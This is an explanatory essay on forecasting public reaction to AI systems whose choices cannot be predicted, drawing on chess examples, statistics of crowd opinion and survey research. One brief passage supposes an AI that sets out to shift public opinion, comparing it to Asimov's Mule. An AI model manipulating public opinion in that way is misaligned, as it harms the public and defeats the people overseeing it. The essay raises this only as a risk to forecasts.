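# Forecasting how people will react to an AI whose choices cannot be predicted

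## The argument: an unpredictable agent and a predictable public

Forecasting public reaction to an AI system means estimating how large numbers of people will respond to what the system does, such as what share will say they are worried or how many will use it. An *aggregate response* is a measured total or average over many people. An *opaque agent* is an agent whose particular choices an observer cannot predict, here because it is more capable than the observer. The argument is that an observer can forecast the aggregate response to an opaque agent even if they cannot forecast the agent's choices.

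No single text appears to state the whole argument. The argument combines work on what a person can know about a smarter agent, mostly from AI safety, with work in statistics and social science on why large groups behave more regularly than their members. Its vocabulary comes from the work on smarter agents, which draws most of its examples from chess.

### Why a smarter agent's moves are hard to predict

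An author cannot work out what a much smarter character would do. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, recounts that the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

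The general form of this is *Vinge's Principle*, which holds that if you could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do in a domain, you would be as capable as it is in that domain. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the standard example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move next could play as well as it did by making the same move. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they cannot have known its moves in advance.

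Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence (a system smarter than any person), that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out predicting every decision precisely, but as Yampolskiy acknowledges, it does not exclude predicting some of them or doing better than chance on average.

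Vinge's Principle does not hold in very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and no agent can surprise them by improving on it. A reader of the Arbital entry also objected that a patient person could "predict" Deep Blue's moves by working through all its computations on paper. The entry restricts the claim to prediction without machine aid, and the reader conceded that the paper method would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle is best read as a claim about what an observer can foresee unaided and in the time available.

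*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports some measurements of the effect, using AlphaZero, a chess program that reached superhuman strength. The researchers looked inside the program for concepts absent from human games and chose chess positions that illustrated them. They asked four grandmasters to find the best continuation in each position, counting an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. The four scored 0%, 25%, 33% and 38%. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations for those positions, they scored between 42% and 58% on new positions built on the same concepts.

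The researchers picked positions likely to be new to humans, so these numbers overstate the general gap, and each grandmaster saw only 12 to 16 positions per test. Still, top grandmasters often could not name the program's move. Their improvement also shows that how opaque an agent is depends partly on how much its observers have studied it.

### Why its results can be easier to predict

A weak player facing Stockfish, a leading chess program, can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make. As of November 2026, chess engine testers rate Stockfish at about 3650, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 768-point lead has an expected score of about 0.99 points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is only a rough guide, because the two ratings come from separate pools of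 players.

*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure of a capable agent's next action while being fairly sure of the result it will reach. As the agent gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that the agent will reach whatever it is steering toward. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends this point from chess to AI systems acting in the world.

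Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive. That confidence is justified only if the visitor knows that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan the trip well enough, and knows the roads. One reader replied that this is not mysterious, because any control system behaves this way. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, it is easy to predict the room temperature but hard to predict when the heating will switch on.

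Your beliefs about a player's individual moves don't determine your belief about the result. Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose you watch Deep Blue play and, before each of its moves, write down a probability for every legal option. Your probabilities can be well calibrated even if you know very little. For example, if there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5%, then moves you rated at 5% will turn up 5% of the time. RandomBlue picks its move by drawing at random from the probabilities you wrote down for Deep Blue. In any given position, you therefore have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you still expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

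For example, suppose that in each position you assign a total probability of 10% to serious blunders because you aren't good enough at chess to recognize them. RandomBlue picks its moves using your probabilities, so your ignorance makes it blunder on one move in ten. Its chance of getting through a 40-move game without a serious blunder is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. Deep Blue blunders far less often than that.

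A surprising move should also change your expectations in opposite directions for the two players. Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, so if it plays something you thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above the one you thought best, and you should now expect to lose faster. When RandomBlue surprises you, it has probably picked a poor move at random, and your prospects have improved.

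Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) contains an earlier version of the comparison, with a randomised Kasparov in place of RandomBlue. One reader objected that the randomised player would never make a dreadful move, because an observer who was sure Kasparov would avoid the move would have given it a probability near zero. This is right about moves the observer can recognise as dreadful, but the randomised player can still make dreadful moves that the observer doesn't recognise.

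RandomBlue shows why it is risky to forecast public reaction by listing an agent's possible actions, putting a probability on each, and adding up the reactions. Every entry in such a list can be sensible and the list can still describe RandomBlue, because it leaves out the fact that a capable agent's actions all serve its goal.

### The argument about people

The argument that the public is easier to forecast than the agent runs as follows.

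1. The agent is opaque: an observer cannot predict its exact actions.
2. People respond mainly to *coarse features* of what the agent does, meaning broad properties such as jobs lost or deaths caused, and much less to the exact actions.
3. In a large group, individual differences in response largely cancel.
4. Therefore an observer can forecast the aggregate response.

An AI system that runs a parcel network might route ten thousand vans in ways that no human dispatcher would think of or understand. Customers notice whether the parcel came and what it cost, and drivers notice whether they still have work. Different routing plans with the same delivery times and layoffs would probably draw much the same public reaction.

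Premise 1 states the difficulty that premises 2 and 3 are meant to overcome, and it doesn't support the conclusion. The conclusion also depends on the forecaster having some idea which coarse features will occur. A forecaster who has no idea can still make a conditional forecast, such as the share of people who would want the system shut down if it put half the drivers out of work.

Parts of this reasoning have precedents. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are simple programs that update a grid of cells step by step. For some of these programs, the only way to learn the exact future state is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that such systems can still be predictable when described without the small-scale detail.

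*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes that researchers predict measurable outcomes of an AI system, such as its performance and safety, instead of trying to anticipate everything it does. One of its examples is a language model that writes a marketing speech. The client wants original, even surprising wording, so researchers would predict the speech's long-term effect on purchases rather than its text, using inputs such as the outline and the make-up of the audience. They would be forecasting how buyers as a group respond to an output nobody can foresee, though the paper presents this as a problem to work on and does not report a test of it.

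The argument about people is easy to confuse with the claim that a capable agent will reach its goal, because both predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. But they rest on different knowledge. An observer needs to know Stockfish's goal and skill to predict that it will win, and needs to know about people to predict how many will watch it play. Either prediction can be right when the other is wrong. An agent might reach its goal without the public noticing, and the public's reaction may be quite foreseeable when an agent fails badly enough to kill someone.

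A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that a pinball's path off the bumpers is also unpredictable, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader answered that Kasparov is a different case. Someone who knows the probability of each bounce can work out from those probabilities alone that the ball will reach the bottom. But knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict the outcome, as RandomBlue shows, because one also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

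Nobody usually steers the share of worried adults toward a figure such as 55%. The share results from many separate responses, so a forecaster can legitimately estimate it from the probabilities of those responses. This stops being true if the agent is itself trying to move public opinion, because the agent is then steering the outcome.

### What past behaviour reveals about an agent

Premise 1 may look too pessimistic, because developers test their systems at length before release. Observers should be able to predict something about a system's future behaviour from a long record of its past behaviour. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied how much such a record helps.

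One encouraging result is a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written for mathematicians. The theorem shows that if an agent keeps making near-optimal decisions when an experimenter changes its environment, an observer can use the agent's choices to reconstruct an approximate model of cause and effect in that environment. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two medical treatments, and a hidden yes-or-no variable determines which one works. The experimenter raises the probability of "yes" step by step until the agent switches treatment. At that point the agent must consider the two treatments equally good, which gives an equation for how effective it believes each one to be. Repeating this for other variables gives the rest of the model.

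A related result shows that for agents that can pursue long chains of goals, the error in the reconstructed model shrinks as the chains get longer, so more capable agents are easier to interpret in this respect. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) improves the rate at which the error shrinks.

However, the medical example assumes the observer knows what the agent wants. Levine notes that when both the agent's goal and its model of the world are unknown, an observer cannot infer them from behaviour alone, because many pairings of goal and model would produce the same choices. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that when an agent is not reliably competent across the relevant goals, an observer can construct a false model of the world that fits the agent's behaviour as well as the true one.

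In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can prove about an AI's choices in a new environment from everything the observer has seen it do in another. They assume that the AI correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the original environment and picks whatever it expects to work best. They define two grades of predictability.

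- An AI is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because that decision would be sub-optimal under every internal model of the world consistent with the AI's past behaviour.
- It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

The test uses the "preference gap", the amount by which the AI expects one decision to do better than another. Outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative has a positive gap over it under every model that fits the record.

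Their running example is a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments perform in its usual patients. Doctors now want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit all the existing data. Under one, the new patients do well 80% of the time on treatment 1 and 20% of the time on treatment 0, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%, so it would choose treatment 0. Nothing in the AI's record shows which model it has. The lowest possible preference gaps are −0.4 in favour of treatment 1 and −0.8 in favour of treatment 0. Neither is above zero, so the AI is not even weakly predictable.

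Observing the AI in several environments narrows these ranges. They widen if its goal is uncertain. If the AI is pursuing something that only correlates with the patient's health, the bounds in one version of the example fall to −0.64 and −0.82. The bounds are weakest when the AI knows about a change whose nature nobody has specified. The bound is then −1 for every pair of decisions, and even a long record doesn't rule anything out.

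Releasing a new AI system to the public often resembles that last case, since the developer knows that conditions will differ from testing but cannot say exactly how. These are results about proof, so an observer willing to settle for probabilities can still draw on other evidence, including what the developer trained the system to do. But the results support premise 1, and they also mean that a clean test record does not guarantee even the broad features of what an agent will do next.

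### What makes a forecast reliable

The argument's conclusion is vague until "can be forecast" is defined. From here on, a reliable forecast means one that comes from a method that meets two conditions.

One is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur. Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. In the chess example, a forecaster who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated without knowing which moves are more likely.

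The other condition is therefore that the method beats the *no-change forecast*, which assumes the next value will equal the last one. Suppose 50% of adults said they were worried about AI in the last survey, a forecaster predicts 58% for the next, and the true figure turns out to be 55%. The forecaster was off by three points and the no-change forecast by five. One such win could be luck, so the comparison has to cover many forecasts. Beating the no-change forecast is harder than it sounds, because it is very nearly correct when opinion barely moves.

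The argument's least disputed premise is that the agent is opaque. The two most open to attack are that people respond mainly to coarse features and that individual differences cancel out. The first would fail if a single detail, such as one sentence a chatbot wrote to one child, could determine the public's reaction. The second would fail under a *common shock*, an event that moves many people in the same direction at once.

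## Why a crowd can be easier to predict than its members

Individual differences largely cancel in the average of a large group when they are unrelated to one another. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether the government should shut down an AI system. One person says yes because the system gave her bad advice that morning, and another says no because his cousin works for the company. A forecaster who knows none of these reasons can still get close to the total, because the reasons are unrelated and those that push toward yes roughly offset those that push toward no.

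### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Let σ be the standard deviation of one person's answer, which measures how far the answer typically falls from what the forecaster expected. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's answers, as the forecaster judges it before the poll. If ρ is 0, learning one person's answer doesn't help the forecaster predict anyone else's. If ρ is 1, everyone answers alike.

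The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average answer of n people is

σ²[(1−ρ)/n + ρ]

The formula comes from the variance of the total. Each of the n people contributes σ² to that variance, and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of people contributes ρσ². Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average. Even a weak correlation can dominate the result because a group of 1,000 people contains 999,000 ordered pairs.

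If the forecaster thinks yes and no are equally likely, σ is 0.5. With 1,000 people and no correlation, the typical error is 0.5 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.05, it is about 11 points, and asking a million people instead of a thousand barely reduces the error.

| Number of people | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
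| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 11.2 |

If the correlation between people's answers, ρ, is 0.05, a crowd of any size is no more predictable than 20 people who answer independently, because 1/ρ = 20.

A single uncertain event can be enough to produce a correlation of 0.05 between people's answers. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI system causes a serious accident before the poll, and that 61% of people will want it shut down if the accident happens and 39% if it doesn't. A forecaster who cannot tell which will happen does best to predict 50%, and will be wrong by about 11 points either way. This corresponds to a correlation of just under 0.05. Once the forecaster knows whether the accident happened, the typical error in predicting a poll of 1,000 people falls to about 1.5 points.

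The correlation between people's reactions depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the crowd. Averaging removes the differences between individuals but leaves the effects of shocks they share. A forecaster has to predict those shocks some other way or make forecasts that are conditional on them.

A powerful AI is a common shock, meaning that it affects many people at once, whereas bad experiences with dentists happen to different people at different times for different reasons. If millions of people use the same model, one update can change how it treats all of them overnight, and news of one failure can reach the whole country in a day. So to predict how a large public will react, forecasters still need to know roughly what the AI will do.

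The formula uses the average correlation over all pairs, so a shock affects the total most when it moves people in the same direction. An event that makes half the country friendlier to AI and the other half more hostile could leave the total roughly unchanged.

### Quetelet's rates and Asimov's psychohistory

In the 1830s, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet drew attention to the regularity of crowds. Each year from 1826 to 1829, French courts tried around 7,000 people for serious crimes and convicted a little over 60% of them. Quetelet later found that the number of marriages in Belgium was steadier from year to year than the number of deaths, even though marriage, unlike most deaths, is a choice.

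Quetelet's explanation was similar to the formula. Accidental causes, such as one person's temper, offset each other across a population. General causes, such as the laws or the price of food, act on everyone and set the rate. He expected the rate to change if the general causes did.

Isaac Asimov turned the idea into fiction in his *Foundation* stories, which began to appear in 1942. The mathematician Hari Seldon invents *psychohistory*, a science that forecasts the behaviour of whole populations. Asimov modelled it on the physics of gases. A physicist cannot follow a single molecule, but can predict the pressure of a gas because pressure is an average over an enormous number of molecules. Psychohistory works only if the population is very large and the people in it do not know the forecasts, since they might then behave differently.

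Seldon's forecasts eventually fail because of the Mule, a mutant who can control other people's emotions. Seldon had not allowed for anyone with that power. In the gas analogy, one individual among billions should make no difference, but the Mule moves many minds in the same direction at once, which raises the correlation between them. An AI that set out to change public opinion could make a forecast fail in the same way.

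### Individual lives are hard to predict

The contrast between crowds and their members would matter little if individuals were easy to predict too. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports an unusually thorough test of whether they are, called the Fragile Families Challenge.

The challenge used a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The data came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children themselves, as well as from tests and home visits. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

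- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the household had faced eviction
- how much material hardship it had suffered
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job in a layoff
- whether the caregiver had taken job training

The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families so participants could build models, and kept the rest for checking and scoring. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions, and many used machine learning.

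The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for predicting every family perfectly. The best submissions scored about 0.2 on grades and material hardship and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if everyone had been predicted to be average. A simple model did almost as well as the best entries using four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and a measure of the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

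Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. One girl's father died after the age-nine survey, her mother became depressed, and the girl's schoolwork got much worse. A boy at an online school spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average for that term was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. These are private causes in the sense of the formula, because one father's death does not affect the grades of a child in another city.

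The organisers may have chosen six unusually difficult outcomes. To check, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*). Most outcomes were again hard to predict. Even on the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a simple one.

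The rates among these families were easier to predict. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy* gives the rates for the families whose outcomes participants could see: 21% of caregivers had lost a job in a layoff, 23% had taken job training, and 6% of households had faced eviction. Anyone who knew these figures could have guessed the rates in the other half of the sample quite well. In a group of 1,000 such families, chance alone would usually move the eviction rate by less than one percentage point.

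That would be much easier than forecasting the rates six years ahead. Participants saw half of the age-15 outcomes, so their data already reflected how the economy had affected all of these families in the meantime, and they did not have to foresee a recession.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The best model trained on official records for about four million people identified 64% of those who had a child. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 45% did not. Another model was trained on a much smaller survey and relied heavily on a question about whether people intended to have children. Its predictions that someone would have a child were correct 91%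 of the time, but it still missed a third of those who had one. Sivak and colleagues also estimated that chance in conception and pregnancy would keep any model from perfect accuracy.

The national number of births is far steadier. Statistics Netherlands counted about 169,000 births in 2020, 179,000 in 2021 and 168,000 in 2022. A forecaster who repeated the 2020 figure would have been off by about 6% for 2021 and by less than 1% for 2022. But if births depended only on chance events in each household, the total would vary by just a few hundred from one year to the next. Most of the 10,000 extra births in 2021, the second year of the covid pandemic, must have had a shared cause.

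### Unstable answers and stable opinion

Opinions are harder to measure than births, because an opinion may not exist until an interviewer asks for it. The political scientist Philip Converse found signs of this in a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side on a typical issue in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping coins.

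Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. In the simplest version, if 13 in 20 people (65%) take the same side twice, then 30% have an opinion and 70% answer at random. Half of the random answerers, or 35% of everyone, take the same side twice by chance, which together with the 30% who have an opinion makes 65%.

The model explained why people's answers in 1960 were as easy to predict from their answers in 1956 as from those in 1958. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1956 answers should have been a worse guide. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. It fitted less well on the others, and Converse supposed that a small group had really changed their minds on those.

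In a panel of 1,000 people who behaved this way, about 350 would switch sides between interviews. But the share saying yes would typically move by only about two percentage points, because nearly equal numbers would switch each way. Smith (1981) notes in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, that the totals in Converse's panel barely moved.

Converse's critics argued that people had real opinions and switched answers because the survey questions were vague. The dispute matters less to a forecaster than to a theorist of democracy, because random noise averages out whatever its source. But a question's wording can also push answers in the same direction, and that effect does not average out. Smith describes an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question explicitly offered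 "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%.

Converse also found that answers were steadiest on questions about jobs and visible social groups, and least steady on remote matters such as foreign aid. This somewhat supports the idea that people respond to coarse features. A question about whether AI is taking people's jobs should get steadier answers than one about how regulators ought to license it.

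The best-known reply to the pessimistic reading of these findings is Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *The Rational Public* (1992), which argues that public opinion as a whole is stable and responds sensibly to events, even if individual answers fluctuate. Their earlier paper, *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (1988), gives some of the main figures. They collected 1,128 policy questions that US pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s.

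- On 58% of the questions, opinion never changed by as much as six percentage points, roughly the smallest change they could distinguish from sampling error.
- Of the 556 larger changes they found, 44% were under ten points.
- Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to show whether opinion swung back and forth, and it did so on only 18% of them.

When opinion did move, Page and Shapiro could nearly always find a reason. Support for spending on the space programme fell during recessions, for example, and support for a military response rose after reports of an attack on US forces or allies. They traced the changes to gradual shifts in society, major events, and new information, especially from television news. These causes all act on many people at once, so according to the formula, their effects should remain after private differences cancel out.

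This is good evidence that public opinion is orderly, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast it. Page and Shapiro explained the changes after they had happened. Finding an event that accounts for a ten-point rise is easier than predicting that the event will cause a rise of ten points and not two. A forecast of no change would also have been hard to beat. In a set of 80 questions that pollsters repeated within weeks or months, the earlier result alone accounted for 85% of the variation in the later one.

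### When mistakes are shared

Page and Shapiro also believed that averaging makes the public wiser than its members. They relied partly on the *Condorcet jury theorem*, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If each of 1,001 people has a 55% chance of answering a question correctly, and they decide independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person has only a 45% chance, the majority will almost always be wrong.

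In the Cato Unbound essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' mistakes about economics mostly point the same way and so compound each other. In one survey, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and only 14% named Social Security, which is many times larger than foreign aid. In another, 47% of the public called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was not a reason. Anyone can check the foreign aid answers against the budget, but counting the immigration answers as mistakes assumes that the economists are right.

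In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Bartels tried to measure how much of this error remains after averaging across voters in six US presidential elections. For each voter, Bartels estimated how a fully informed person with a similar social background would have voted. A voter's actual chance of voting for a given candidate differed from this estimate by about ten percentage points on average. If these differences had been independent, they would have cancelled out in an electorate of tens of millions. Instead, sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

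Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy questions from surveys in 1988 and 1992. Althaus found that the uneven spread of political knowledge across social groups can noticeably distort the overall result. The public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed. Both studies depend on the assumption that well-informed people hold the views that others like them would hold if they knew more, but people who follow politics closely may differ from their neighbours in other ways.

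These critics measure error against what an informed public would think, but a forecaster needs to predict what the actual public will think. A shared mistake is easy to forecast if it lasts. Caplan observes that most of today's economic misconceptions were already familiar in Adam Smith's time, so a forecaster could safely have predicted that they would persist for more than two centuries. A shared belief ruins a forecast when it appears or changes without warning.

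The criticism still affects the argument about AI in two ways. If people's mistakes are correlated, their reactions to a new event probably will be too, so forecasters should not assume that ρ is near zero. Forecasters also cannot work out the public's reaction from the facts alone, because it depends on the coarse features people think they see. If an AI system halved the number of road deaths but most people believed it had increased them, they would react as if it had.

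### When people react to each other

The variance formula applies to a single round of answers. Over a longer period, people also respond to one another, and the average can become unpredictable even without an outside shock. The historian Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, makes this objection to Asimov in *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*. Asimov began the *Foundation* stories decades before mathematicians understood chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. Chaos can arise when a system's parts interact nonlinearly, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes. Turchin thinks chaos is virtually certain in human societies, however large.

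A toy example shows how this can happen. Let x be the share of people who discuss an AI product this week, and suppose that next week's share is always 4x(1−x). Talk spreads while few people are talking and dies away once nearly everyone has heard enough. The rule has no randomness, and no differences between individuals are left to average out. Yet if the share starts at 30.0%, it will be about 4% after ten weeks, while a start of 30.1%, which no poll could reliably distinguish from 30.0%, leads to about 62%.

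Real publics don't follow such a simple rule, and most of the opinions that Page and Shapiro studied were far steadier. The danger is greatest where people copy each other quickly, as in a cascade, where each person acts because others already have.

Turchin thinks history can be chaotic and still follow a recognisable pattern, in which individual actions bring a peak forward, delay it, or change its height but don't prevent it. On this basis he predicted a peak of political violence around 2020, give or take a few years. The United States did have widespread unrest in 2020 and an attack on its Capitol in January 2021, but one success with such a wide window is only modest evidence for the theory. The forecast named no exact date or particular event, which fits Turchin's view that precise predictions decades ahead are science fiction.

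## Choosing a quantity that depends little on the agent's exact choices

A forecaster who cannot predict what an AI system will do should look for a public reaction that would be much the same for most of the things it might do. For example, the share of adults who worry about AI may rise by a few points whether the year's bad news is about layoffs or a crash, while the size of a street protest can depend on which company was responsible and who died.

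### Separating the agent's part of the uncertainty

Let R be the response to forecast, such as the share of adults who say they are worried, and let A be what the agent does. The *law of total variance* splits the forecaster's uncertainty about R into two parts:

Var(R) = E[Var(R|A)] + Var(E[R|A])

Here E means the average and the vertical bar means "given". E[Var(R|A)] is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew what the agent was going to do. It comes from everything else, such as sampling error and unrelated news. Var(E[R|A]) is the uncertainty due to the agent. To calculate it, the forecaster works out the expected response to each possible action and takes the variance of those responses, weighting each action by its probability. The square root of Var(E[R|A]), called the *agent spread*, is in the same units as R.

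The formula follows from splitting the forecaster's error, R − E[R], into the sum of R − E[R|A], the error that would remain if the action were known, and E[R|A] − E[R], the error from not knowing it. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the two parts of the formula plus a cross term, which is zero because R − E[R|A] averages to zero for each action.

In the earlier shutdown poll example, the agent spread was the 11 points of error that came from not knowing whether there would be an accident. The argument that an unpredictable agent can still draw a predictable public reaction holds for a given R only if the agent spread is small.

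How small the agent spread needs to be depends on the decision. For someone who only needs to know whether most adults are worried, a spread of three points hardly matters if the expected figure is near 65%, but it could change the answer if the expected figure is 51%.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. They show the change, in percentage points, in two responses across three kinds of possible year, which differ in what AI systems visibly do. *Concern* is the share of adults who say AI worries them. *Salience* is the share who name AI as an important problem without being prompted.

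| Kind of year | Probability | Change in concern | Change in salience |
|--|--|--|--|
| Quiet | 0.6 | +1 | 0 |
| Visible job losses | 0.3 | +5 | +3 |
| Major accident | 0.1 | +9 | +20 |

The expected change in concern is 0.6×1 + 0.3×5 + 0.1×9 = 3 points. The three possible changes differ from this by −2, 2 and 6 points. The squared differences, weighted by probability, sum to 0.6×4 + 0.3×4 + 0.1×36 = 7.2, so the agent spread is the square root of 7.2, or about 2.7 points.

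The expected change in salience is almost the same, at 2.9 points, but its agent spread is about 5.9. The forecaster knows equally little about the agent in both cases, but this adds more than twice as much uncertainty to the forecast of salience. About 85% of the variance in salience comes from the one-in-ten chance of an accident.

This also affects how easily a forecaster can beat the no-change forecast. Leaving other sources of error aside, predicting the expected rise in concern gives a typical error of 2.7 points, a third less than the no-change forecast's 4.0. For salience, the same approach reduces the typical error by only a tenth, from 6.5 points to 5.9.

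A short track record can hide the problem. If each year is independent, there is a 59% chance of five years without a major accident. In those years, salience would look steadier than concern, because its spread across quiet years and years of job losses is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for concern. So before choosing a quantity because it has barely moved in recent polls, a forecaster should consider how a rare event would change it.

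### Ranking the usual targets

The list below ranks seven common targets roughly from smallest to largest agent spread. The ranking is a judgement based on how each reaction comes about, since nobody can rerun a year with a different agent to measure the spread.

1. **Direction of sentiment.** In the example, concern rises in all three kinds of year, so a forecaster can predict a rise without knowing which kind is coming. If unrelated influences add normally distributed noise of about two points, the prediction will be right about 81% of the time.
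2. **Vote shares.** Most people vote on other grounds. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in the US midterm elections of November 2026, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That left about 3 in 10 for every other subject.
3. **Level of use.** People keep using a product out of habit and because it saves them time or money. Withdrawing the product or sharply raising its price would change that, but many other actions would not.
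4. **Support for regulation.** Answers reflect lasting views about companies and government as well as recent events. An accident would probably raise support, but there may be little room for it to rise if most people already favour stricter rules.
5. **Salience.** People name only a few problems when asked, so AI competes with prices, wars and everything else in the news. One vivid event can multiply a small figure several times over.
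6. **Protest.** A protest needs only a tiny part of the public. An incident that brings out one adult in 1,000 would barely register in a poll, but in a country with 250 million adults it would put 250,000 people on the streets.
7. **The date of a law.** A few legislators control the timing, so there is no large crowd whose differences can cancel. Dates also magnify small errors. If support rises by one point a year and a law passes once support reaches 60%, a three-point error in today's figure moves the predicted date by three years.

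A quantity can depend little on the agent's choices and still be hard to forecast. Vote shares depend little on those choices only because AI has little effect on them, and the forecaster still faces all the usual uncertainty about elections. The winner of a close election is far more sensitive to the agent's choices than the vote shares are, since a shift of half a point can change who wins.

Forecasters can sometimes replace a difficult target with a related one that is easier to predict. Suppose an accident raises salience by 20 points for three months and has no effect after that, so it adds only 5 points to the annual average. If job losses still add 3 points all year, the agent spread of the annual average is about 1.8 points instead of 5.9. Similarly, it is easier to predict whether a law will pass by 2030 than to predict the month it will pass.

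The easier question still has to be worth answering. For example, the annual average is little help to a government press office that needs to know how many people will be alarmed in the week after an accident.

### Defining coarse features

The three kinds of year in the example are coarse features, so the forecaster doesn't have to list every action a capable agent might take. They are useful only if different observers would classify the same year the same way. "A major accident" is too vague, because one observer might count a stock market crash and another might count only events that kill people.

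A usable definition gives a threshold, a source and a deadline. An example is "By 31 December, at least three of five named national newspapers have reported that an AI system caused ten or more deaths in one event." Newspaper reports suit this purpose better than an official inquiry's findings, because an inquiry may take years, and in the meantime people react to what they believe happened.

The definition must not mention the reaction. If the category is "an event that alarms the public", the forecast that such an event will raise concern is true by definition and therefore uninformative. The categories also need a rule for overlaps, such as counting a year with both layoffs and an accident as an accident year. A simple check is to have two people separately classify ten past years, using the definitions and the same old news reports, and see how often they disagree.

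Categories can also be too coarse. Let C be the category that the agent's action falls into. The same law then splits the agent's part of the variance again:

Var(E[R|A]) = Var(E[R|C]) + E[Var(E[R|A] | C)]

Var(E[R|C]) is the variance in reactions that the forecaster captures by treating every action in a category alike. E[Var(E[R|A] | C)] is the variance the forecaster misses because people react differently to actions within the same category.

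Suppose the 20-point rise in salience after an accident is an average of two equally likely cases: 10 points if the victims are factory workers and 30 if they are schoolchildren. The true agent spread is then about 6.7 points, not 5.9. A forecaster who correctly foresaw "a major accident" and predicted a 20-point rise would be off by 10 points in either case.

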